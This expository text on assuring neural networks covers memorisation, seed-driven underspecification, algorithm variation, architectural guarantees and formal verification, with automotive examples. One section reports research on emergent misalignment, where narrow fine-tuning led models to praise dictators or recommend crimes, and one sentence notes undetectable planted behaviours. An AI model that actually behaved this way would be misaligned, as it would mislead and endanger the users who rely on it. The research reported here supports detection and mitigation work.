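The counting network stopped meeting REQ_20 when one weight changed, although its architecture stayed the same. An assessor who reviews only a pedestrian detector's architecture therefore learns little about what it will do. Researchers have tested how much behaviour varies between networks with the same or nearly the same architecture by changing the labels, the random starting point or a few thousand training examples.

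### Real labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the correct labels the first time and random labels the second, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". They kept the training settings the same.

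| Labels used in training | Accuracy on the training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score 10% on the new photographs. The random labels followed no rule, so the network must have memorised them. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

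Zhang and colleagues also prove that memorising needs surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each if it has 2n + d weights. Suppose that a weighted sum of the pixels turns three photographs into z = 1, z = 2 and z = 3:

```
h1 = ReLU(z)
h2 = ReLU(z - 1)
h3 = ReLU(z - 2)
y  = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + w3·h3
```

The output weights 0, 1 and −2 give the labels 0, 1, 0, while 1, −2 and 2 give 1, 0, 1. Each further photograph needs one more node, which outputs zero for all the earlier photographs and so can correct the new photograph's label without changing theirs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the network in the table had.

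A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a large network has learned its task. Testing on new photographs shows that the network has memorised its labels, but inspecting its internals might not. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports the same experiment with data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering images during training. Networks trained on random labels learned useful features in all but their last layers, and memorised the labels only in those last layers. An engineer who examined the early layers would find sensible features, even though the network's answers on new photographs would be no better than chance.

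### Fifty networks with the same test score

Training is partly random even when the labels are not. The training program starts from random weights and usually shuffles the examples, and a number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training). The two sensor networks are a small example, since they agree on every reading in the table but not on all other readings.

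D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary held-out photographs and on severely altered versions of them.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Spread between networks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
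| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, about 95% of such networks score between 15% and 24%. These scores showed no clear correlation with the scores on ordinary photographs, so picking the network with the best ordinary score would not have helped much. However, 50 networks are too few to rule out a weak correlation. A larger classifier trained on far more data had the same problem. Its 30 copies averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs with a spread of 0.1 points, but the spread rose to 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

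The medical experiment used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the 287 images from this camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Scores tend to vary more on small test sets, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 0.7% of the time. Two of the copies also gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. A clinic with that camera could not use the standard test to find out whether it had a good or a bad copy.

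Their evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Accuracy for one of the four skin types varied between copies more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but testing four types would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time.

These differences are harder to fix than a gap in the data. If all 50 classifiers failed on the same pixelated photographs, engineers could add such photographs to the training set. They can also do that when the copies differ, but nothing in the data or the design explains why one copy is worse than another. The seed also complicates comparisons between designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical-imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they call one model better than another, because part of the difference may come from the seed.

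### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks can also give identical answers while working differently inside. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A clock face adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Many of these networks represent the numbers as points on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms for computing the sum from those points. The Clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock face, such as 10 and 3, 0 and 1, or 5 and 8, have midpoints on the same line through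 the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The pairs 3 and 9, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the answer is uncertain for pairs that come close. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c show the difference:

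```
Clock:  score(c) = cos(w(a + b - c))
Pizza:  score(c) = |cos(w(a - b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b - c))
```

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers, which depends on how the network arranges them around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles with different arrangements. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

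The strength of attention largely determined which algorithm appeared. The Clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplying signals, and attention can do this. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU nodes can compute as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The researchers varied a setting from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Low settings produced Pizza networks and high settings produced Clock networks, with a sharp change between them that occurred at a higher setting in wider networks. To tell the two apart, the researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little a network's confidence in the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85.

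The attention setting is part of the design, so this experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one with 50 seeds. It shows that a small design change can alter the internal method without changing any answer. The two algorithms don't cover all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that passed the test used circles, and the researchers left most of the other arrangements for later study.

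Other researchers dispute that the algorithms are different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one general method, in which each group of nodes narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the groups together single out the sum. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of ReLU nodes formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, and they conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. The measured gap between 0.17 and 0.85 remains, so part of the dispute is about how different two networks must be to count as running different algorithms. Whichever view is right, an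 assessor has to check an explanation again for each new network, because testing all 3,481 sums could not reveal such a gap.

### Broad effects of a narrow change

Companies often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of examples. This leaves the architecture unchanged but can alter the model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover, so retesting only the subject they do cover can miss serious changes. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

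*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports their rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. In the main control, Betley's team presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. Secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The controls suggest the apparent purpose of the examples matters more than the code itself.

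Others have reproduced the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the training procedure on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, while Betley's team had reported 4.7% for the same model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. This caused broad misalignment in every field. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

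Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds further support by showing that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

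Nadaf tested the idea in a model with 14 billion weights. The model processed the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and Nadaf took the directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not separate the broad effect from the narrow one. In Nadaf's own runs with code, models trained on the security-course version gave 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain insecure code, which is the reverse of the result from Betley's control.

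*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives further evidence that the effect is fragile, reporting that it depends on seemingly minor properties of the examples. A few good examples at first appeared to correct the misaligned models, but differences in answer length largely explained this. Wang's team had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment. A developer who relies on such a repair should check it with answers of matching length.

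The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or discrimination, they measured how much of the possible increase took place:

```
shift = (rate after - rate before) / (1 - rate before)
```

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Nearly all the example sets had a harmless version with the same questions, and these versions caused almost no shift. In these models, insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions but produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a developer using only those questions would have missed it.

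Domingues and colleagues list three competing explanations for the broad effect: a persona already present in the model, the intent that the examples imply, and properties of the training process. They consider the question open. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may come from the random seed.

Qwen3.8-27B, the most resistant model, shifted very little, possibly because of its architecture. The fine-tuning method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism. The researchers suggested this explanation but did not test it.

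### What an architecture can guarantee

Some properties do follow from the design alone. Suppose the last step of a steering network is

```
steering angle = 30 · tanh(z)
```

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the steering angle cannot exceed 30 degrees in either direction, whatever the weights. This limit would hold even if the network were trained on random labels and steered the car into a wall.

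An architecture can also guarantee symmetry, meaning that swapping the two inputs does not change the output. One of the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied turns each number into a list of values and passes on only the sum of the two lists. The sum does not depend on the order, so the network must give the same answer for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. The counting network is also symmetric because both of its nodes use only x1 + x2.

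A network is monotonic if its output never falls when an input rises. An engineer might want this so that braking force never falls as closing speed rises. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves layer by layer that a network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease. Raising an input cannot lower the sums in the first layer, so it cannot lower that layer's activations, and the same holds for each later layer up to the output. Designers can keep the weights from being negative by using the squares of the trained numbers as weights. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses such a network for the probability that a patient has suffered an event by a given date, because that probability cannot fall as time passes.

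*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this hard guarantee from soft methods, which only encourage monotonicity during training. Engineers therefore have to test whether a network trained with a soft method is monotonic, as they would test any other learned behaviour.

Every guarantee also rules out some behaviour, which may include the required behaviour. No monotone network can meet REQ_20, because the output has to rise when one sensor reports an obstacle and fall again when both do. A design that receives only the sum x1 + x2 can meet REQ_20 for readings of 0 and 1, but must give two readings of 0.5 the same output as one 0 and one 1. The output of a ReLU network without negative weights can only bend upwards, so such a network cannot represent a braking force that rises with speed and then levels off. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*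 (2026) proposes a design that combines maximum and minimum operations, and proves that this design is monotone for any allowed weights.

These guarantees work best for quantities that engineers can name, such as speed or age. Monotonicity in the pixels would be useless for a camera network, because brightening a particular pixel doesn't consistently make a picture look more like a pedestrian. The network's designers can still limit its output, but whether it recognises a child on a scooter depends on training.

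### What to repeat after retraining

When a carmaker retrains its detector with the same architecture, some of the old evidence still applies.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Review of the code that runs the network, and its speed and memory use | Keep |
| Limits, symmetry or monotonicity that follow from the design | Keep, after checking that the new weights obey any constraint, such as having no negative values |
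| Requirements and the review of unchanged training data | Keep while the intended use stays the same |
| Tests on held-out data and stress tests | Repeat on the network that will go into the car |
| Proofs that depend on the values of the weights | Repeat |
| Node labels, circuits and alarm thresholds based on activations | Repeat |

This applies even if only the seed has changed. The results from the 50 image classifiers show why a stress test of one copy is poor evidence about another. A proof about one copy does not carry over either, since only some of the motion predictors that Cheng and colleagues trained met their safety property. A carmaker could train ten copies and test them all to learn how reliable its training procedure is, but if the procedure produced a bad network one time in ten, all ten copies would still pass about 35% of the time. The copy that goes into the car therefore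 needs its own tests.

After fine-tuning, the carmaker also has to repeat tests on subjects that the new examples did not cover. If it fine-tunes an in-car assistant on answers about maintenance, it should check how the assistant responds to a driver who feels ill or asks for a faster route. Those tests should include more than the usual eight questions, which did not reveal the change that fine-tuning on insecure code caused in the open models.

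## What can be proved about a neural network

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a stated set, not just the inputs that engineers tested. The search for such proofs is called formal verification. It requires the network's weights but no account of what any node means, so it avoids the disputes about features and circuits. Retraining invalidates any proof that depends on the weights.

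### A proof by hand

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

Take the counting network again, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. Suppose that a sensor reading can be off by up to 0.2, and that the car treats any output above 0.5 as a disagreement. When the first sensor reports an obstacle and the second reports a clear road, REQ_20 becomes

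```
precondition:   0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.2
postcondition:  y > 0.5
```

Infinitely many readings meet the precondition, so nobody can test them all. A verification program instead looks for a counterexample, which here is an allowed reading with y at or below 0.5. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property. Everything in the network is a plain weighted sum except the ReLU, which the program replaces with two cases:

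```
on:   sum ≥ 0  and  h = sum
off:  sum ≤ 0  and  h = 0
```

Once every node is fixed as either on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. But 300 nodes have 2 to the power 300 on-off combinations, or about 10 to the power 90, which is too many to check one by one.

Bounds can rule out many of these combinations in advance. Here x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the sum inside h1 is always positive and h1 is always on. The sum inside h2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 can be on or off. The value of h1 therefore ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, and that of h2 from 0 to 0.2. The lowest output these ranges allow is 0.8 − 2·0.2 = 0.4, which is too low to prove the property.

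In fact no reading produces 0.4. The node h1 is at 0.8 only when s is 0.8, and h2 is at 0.2 only when s is 1.2. Treating the nodes separately has combined the worst values from two different inputs. Splitting h2 into its two cases repairs this:

```
h2 off (s ≤ 1):  y = s                      between 0.8 and 1
h2 on  (s ≥ 1):  y = s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s   between 0.8 and 1
```

The output is above 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof. If the readings could be off by 0.6, the program would find a counterexample, such as x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0, where y is only 0.4.

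Every split can double the work, so programs first try to tighten the bounds in a cheaper way. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a common one, which encloses an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u(z - l) / (u - l)      for any α from 0 to 1
```

For h2, z is s − 1, and the upper line is 0.5(s − 1) + 0.1. Substituting it into the formula for y gives y ≥ s − (s − 1) − 0.2 = 0.8. The s cancels because, unlike a fixed range, the line shows how h2 depends on the input. The upper bound on y depends on the choice of α.

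| Method | Lowest possible y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Each node separately | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Lines, with α = 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Lines, with α = 1/2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Two cases for h2 | 0.8 | 1 |

With the right α, the lines give the exact answer for this small network. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up from layer to layer, and the bounds may again be too loose. The program can then either return "unknown" or keep splitting cases, which will eventually give an answer but may take longer than a human lifetime.

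### Collision advice for aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early success. Earlier dedicated programs had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex handled networks with 300, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which the prototype replaced with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

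Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
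| Six properties, each about one network in one region of inputs | 1 each | Proved for 4, counterexample for 1, out of time for 1 |

The proofs of the first property took 2.7 hours per network on average. The counterexample in the last row is an input for which a network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

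The 35 counterexamples in the second row, however, exposed a fault in the property rather than in the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. An assurance case that listed only successful proofs would leave out this kind of evidence, which helps an assessor judge how well the developers understood what they wanted.

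Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. For one input, they proved in 6 seconds that changing each number by up to 0.01 could not change the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. They could extend such a proof to all inputs at once only for small networks.

The program that implements Reluplex rounds numbers, as ordinary software does, and rounding errors could in principle make it report an incorrect proof. Katz and colleagues monitored the errors and corrected for them, but say that this doesn't guarantee correct results.

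### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause joins three statements with "or", such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU nodes can do the logic:

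```
not a         =  1 - a
a or b or c   =  1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c)
```

A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if all the clauses are true. A program that could quickly prove "the output never reaches n" for any such network could therefore quickly determine whether any given set of clauses can all be true at once.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original proof had flaws. Network inputs can be any number between 0 and 1, so the proof needs an extra piece of network that admits only values close to 0 or 1. The piece that Katz and colleagues used let every value through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

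```
ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2
```

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired their version in a different way. The theorem now stands, and Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it stays in the same family for any activation function made of straight pieces.

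Sälzer and Lange also attribute the difficulty to having to determine whether each ReLU node is on or off. If the number of these nodes has a fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately with the rest of the problem. The theorem is about the worst case, so it rules out a method that is fast for all networks (if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed), but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to prove the first property for 41 collision-avoidance networks, a tiny fraction of the possible on/off combinations.

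### Motion predictors trained on the same data

The motion predictor in Cheng and colleagues' motorway study takes in 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. It outputs a suggested sideways velocity and acceleration. The safety property is that it must never output a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and calculated the largest leftward velocity that each could output in that situation.

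| Network (layers × nodes per layer) | Largest velocity to the left (m/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found in time | – |
| 4 × 60, proving only a limit of 3 m/s | At most 3 | 3.1 hours |

Some of the networks failed to meet the property, but the table doesn't show which ones because Cheng and colleagues don't give the limit for passing. With a limit of 1 m/s, only the two smallest would certainly pass.

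The worst case was 0.47 m/s for the network with 20 nodes per layer and 2.11 m/s for the one with 25. The networks differ in both size and the random start of training, so the table cannot separate the two effects. The last two rows show that the program could not find the exact maximum for the largest network but could prove a limit of 3 m/s. An engineer who needs only a limit should therefore ask the program to prove one, not to find the maximum.

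### What verification programs can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the latest one, which ended in July 2026. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks include these:

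| Network | Number of weights | What the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | The ten Reluplex properties, with about two minutes for each question |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to photographs of 32 by 32 pixels |
| Image classifiers for 100 or 200 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to small photographs |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image |

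The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the competition it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left 209 open. The image classifiers in the third row account for 400 questions, so it must have answered at least 191 of those. All 18 questions about VGG-16 could be among the 209 it left open. The total therefore shows that verification now works for some networks with a few million weights, but not that it works for VGG-16, which has 138 million.

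A success rate of 94% does not carry over to other networks. Some of the benchmarks are harder than average because they leave out questions that a simple method can answer. Others are easy. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that tries an attack and then calculates line bounds without splitting, answered 1,551 questions.

The networks are also simpler than their names suggest. The vision transformers have two or three layers, use an easier kind of normalisation than usual, and classify only about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. In a benchmark about chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden nodes classifies the list. The proof covers only this classifier. If the language model turned an unexpected wording into a list outside the proven region, the proof would not apply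 to that wording.

The regions are also small. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one step on a scale of 255. In one benchmark, a robot's camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. These limits reflect what the programs can prove, and a carmaker would need to show that they also match how much real images vary.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but this involves a trade-off with accuracy. One benchmark uses classifiers trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10 photographs. One of them classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and for 66.0% α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and stayed the same under changes of up to two colour steps. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 60.3%. Part of that drop may be due to the program running out of time, which happened on 14% of the photographs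 for the wider network and 7% for the other.

An assessor also has to ask whether the verification program is correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another program, Agate, gave 955 because of a last-minute bug. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. But the organisers usually notice a false proof only when another program produces a valid counterexample, so they would miss an error that every program shares. Two benchmarks address this with questions whose answers are known in advance. One uses networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, much like those in the hardness proof.

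Rounding is also still a problem because many verification programs use exact arithmetic in their analysis, while the network in the car will run with rounded numbers. A borderline case can therefore come out differently on different machines. The organisers eventually want every verification program to produce a proof that a separate, simpler checker can confirm, so that a carmaker could rely on the checker instead of the whole program.

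### Checking every point on a grid

The "safety net" method avoids these difficulties by checking a network on every point of a grid and correcting its mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies it to simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft collision system. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center took the correct advice from a table and stored it for each input that a network got wrong. In use, the system checks these stored corrections first and runs the network only if the input isn't among them.

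| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, even if the networks are poor. A bad network only makes the list of corrections longer. The assurance argument therefore depends on the full check and the list, and doesn't require anyone to explain what the nodes do.

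The guarantee covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is almost never exactly on one, so the system rounds its situation to the nearest point and gives the advice stored there. The original design instead blended the values of neighbouring points, so the two designs can give different advice between points. An earlier version of the method, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, used formal verification to cover whole boxes of inputs, including the space between points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

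"Correct" also means only that the advice agrees with the table. The check doesn't establish whether following the table avoids collisions. The simplified horizontal system keeps the number of inputs low by fixing the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The German researchers estimate that a grid for the full specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system. A computer might still be able to check that many, but no table of right answers exists for photographs of streets.

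### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

General verification programs do not use information about what the nodes mean, but a correct human explanation can make a proof much shorter. In the counting network, an engineer who notices that both nodes depend only on x1 + x2 can replace the two inputs with their sum. Jason Gross and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

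Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible sequences, and running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But the attention head in these networks gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this mechanism by showing that a larger number always receives sufficiently more attention than a smaller one, whatever else is in the sequence. It can check combinations of two or three numbers instead of whole sequences, and there are only 262,144 combinations of three.

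Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Each strategy proves a minimum accuracy for the network. Shorter proofs generally gave lower guarantees, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave higher ones. This makes the guarantee a useful test of an explanation. The proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a convincing description can't hide a part of the mechanism that the analyst overlooked.

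That requirement is also the method's main difficulty. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern. In normal operation they largely cancel out, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which their effects all add up. Over several layers these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. The unexplained remainder of a sparse autoencoder presents the same obstacle, except that here adding the remainder back in makes the proof longer.

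Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the ReLU layer of a network that adds with the Pizza algorithm. All these tasks are small enough to check completely without an explanation, which makes them good for testing the method but doesn't show whether it can prove anything useful about a network too large for a full check.

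### Theorems about explanations

Finding which nodes explain a network's output can be as hard as proving a property of the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed questions such as which is the smallest set of nodes that gives the network's output on its own. They prove that many of these questions are intractable for networks made of ordinary layers of nodes, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

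Like the theorem about verification, this one concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. There are also fast methods for answering some more modest questions about circuits. For an assessor, the result is mainly a reason to distrust claims that a circuit is the smallest possible. The practical methods that produced the circuits in earlier sections are shortcuts, so a carmaker that presents a circuit of 200 nodes usually can't rule out a different one with 50.

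A second theorem concerns attribution methods, which score how much each input number contributed to an output. One of these, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input and moves in a straight line to the actual one:

```
score of an input = (actual value - baseline value)
                    × average slope of the output along the way
```

The scores are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. They are also linear, so if a network is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing on some common questions, such as whether the output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly. The proof assumes that the network could be any function in a rich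 enough set, and ordinary neural networks form such a set.

A braking controller with one input shows how this happens. Let x be the closing speed, scaled from 0 to 1, and compare

```
f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) - 4·ReLU(x - 0.5)
```

Both functions output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method with a baseline of 0 must give the speed a score of 1 in both. Yet at full speed, a small increase makes f brake harder and g brake less, so an engineer cannot use the score to determine which function is in the car. With several inputs, completeness determines only the sum of the scores, and the proof also needs linearity.

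The theorem applies only to methods with these two properties and to questions about how the output responds to changes, so it does not rule out attribution for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on suitable inputs. Here, an engineer could run the network at 0.99 and at 1 and compare the outputs.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also planted behaviours that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the network.

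### No formula for a pedestrian

The main obstacle to proving how a network responds to pedestrians is that nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a precondition on pixel values. Faster verification programs would not remove this obstacle. The precondition would have to include a child on a scooter and a man half hidden by a bus, but exclude a poster of a runner. A program that could correctly check this condition from the pixels would itself be a pedestrian detector, and would be more accurate than the network being verified.

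Engineers therefore usually take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove instead that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by a small amount. This is useful because small changes can cause a network to give the wrong answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel changes. But a proof about small changes to one photograph leaves out almost everything that happens on a road. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat change far more than the proof allows.

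*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, describes a way to cover more inputs. A program groups similar examples that have the same label, and a verification program then finds how far from the centre of each group the network's answer stays the same. The resulting regions are usually larger than those around single inputs, and a monitor in the car could check whether a new input falls inside one. The proof shows that the network gives the same label throughout a region, but that label may be wrong for some of the inputs. When the inputs are a few measured quantities, an expert can judge whether one label makes sense for the whole region, but with pixels the same lack of a definition hinders this judgement.

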